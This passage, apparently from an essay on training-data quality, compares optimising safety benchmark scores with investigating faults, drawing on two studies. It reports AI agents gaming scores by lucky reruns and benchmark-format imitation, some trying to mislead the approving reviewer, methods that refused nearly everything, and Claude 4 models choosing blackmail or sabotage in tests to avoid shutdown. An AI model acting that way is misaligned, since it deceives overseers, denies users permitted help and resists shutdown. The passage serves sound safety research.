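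The researchers designed the score carefully. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not ignore a difficult benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that their best methods would also be tested on another benchmark.

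Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the fault in almost all of the simulated conversations run with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, although the researchers could not test and revise theirs.

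Optimising a single benchmark worked much less well. When a team of agents could see only one score for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%, respectively. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, some methods earned high scores by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The researchers had included a check for this, which rejected those methods.

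Even with several benchmarks, moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top added little safety. Chen and colleagues took four methods from different points on the leaderboard and audited them for deception, using a scale on which lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one in the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Results for prompt injection were similar. Two faults are not enough to establish a rule, but a builder could fairly suspect that the last gains in a benchmark score mostly do not reflect better behaviour.

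A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. The researchers reported none of the 39 as a winning method. The monitor was another Claude model, so it may have missed some cheating.

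A human builder can make the most common of these mistakes unintentionally. If a score has a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of ten runs of an unchanged pipeline will be about three points above its true average. Someone who tried ten new prompts and kept the best could easily mistake that difference for an improvement.

All ten of the agents' winning methods also made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general ability passed these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic adds that nobody has tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

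In a separate run on sycophancy, agents could change the training data freely but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They proposed more methods than any other team but closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents with no such restriction. Letting them add one new term to the training objective raised the figure to 18.7%. This was one run of each kind on one small model, but in that case better prompts and filters could not have solved the problem, because most of it wasn't in the data.

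### "Teaching Claude Why"

A few months earlier, other researchers at the company, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), studied why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they first tried the obvious way to raise a model's score on these tests. They generated about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well and trained a model on them, but the results were disappointing.

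Every one of those examples would have passed an audit for correct behaviour, yet training on them reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers had the generator explain the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large brought it to about 1%. This kind of training almost solved the problem by the measure the researchers were optimising, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on cases like the test had made the test less useful for detecting the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

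The researchers also considered three possible causes: the safety training was rewarding bad behaviour, other training was producing it as a side effect, or the safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the cause was mainly a gap. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. In situations the training hadn't covered, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In one test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

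That diagnosis suggested teaching the model general principles. In the dataset that worked best, which looked nothing like the test, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model did as well on the blackmail tests after training on about 3 million tokens of this data as it did after training on 85 million tokens of imitation tests. The advice dataset also gave the best overall result in the separate audit. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs helped too, though they weren't about blackmail.

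A fix that works doesn't prove the diagnosis, since better data might have helped whatever the cause was. The researchers also did a good deal of optimising by trying many versions of their datasets. A final rewrite of each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude mattered far more than the other steps. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, a difference that would be hard to guess from reading the data.

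Kutasov and colleagues still consider training on the test cases sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, where the test covers more or less the whole fault. Blackmail, however, was a symptom of something broader. This difference also helps explain why the automated researchers did better with a similar-looking approach, because their scores combined several different tests of each fault. When they had only one test, their methods failed to carry over as well.

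### Objections to investigating

Nobody can read millions of items, but an investigator doesn't have to. In the goblin case a program compared the responses, and in Dolci a program grouped the pairs, so that people could read a small number of items that were likely to matter. A single cause can also produce many errors. One pattern produced 94% of the wrong expected outputs in the X-Coder audit, and one bug caused roughly 2,000 bad scores in UltraFeedback. Even the automated researchers' optimisation began with people inspecting about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before using it.

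The case for optimising a score instead of investigating faults is stronger once the common causes are gone. If the remaining errors have a hundred different causes, finding each one may cost more than it saves. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150. Readers also can't see some faults in the data, such as traits that one model passes to another through lists of numbers.

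Models often tolerate random errors, which is a second argument for not worrying about a few bad items. But the builder has to look at the errors to know whether they are random, and the goblins would not even have counted as errors in most audits.

Judging the student by its results, without understanding its data, would be reasonable if the measured results covered everything the student will do. Dolci's builders wanted a good general model and tested for one, but they had no reason to write a test for fish killed by flatulence. Averages can also hide problems, as they did with the physics flattery.

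Still, the practical view is right that an explanation isn't worth much until it has improved something. People readily find patterns in fifty bad examples, and some of those patterns will be accidents. The fan fiction pairs seemed to explain the habit fully until the researchers removed them and the habit remained. So an investigation has to end in an experiment, in which investigators remove the suspected cause and generate or train again. They then need scores as much as optimisers do, to measure whether the fault has disappeared from new outputs.

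### When to investigate and when to optimise

It makes sense to read the data first, because an afternoon's reading takes much less effort than training a model and shows whether investigating or optimising is likely to work. Investigating is worthwhile if the faults resemble one another, if they cluster in one source or type of request, or if a single case could do serious harm. It is also worthwhile when the model's output will train the next model, since a slight tendency can grow with every round. A sudden, unexplained improvement deserves as much attention as a sudden drop.

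Optimising a score makes sense when the builder understands the important faults, the remaining errors look scattered, and the builder can measure what they want in several different ways. The builder should decide in advance how many versions to try, rerun the best-scoring version to check that its score wasn't luck, and keep at least one test out of the tuning. If the test covers the whole of a narrow problem, such as whether a program can parse every output, tuning until it passes is fine.

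If the proxy score keeps rising while the withheld test score stays flat, that is a reason to stop optimising and go back to reading the data, starting with the items that have the highest proxy scores. In Gans's example, output C would be among them.
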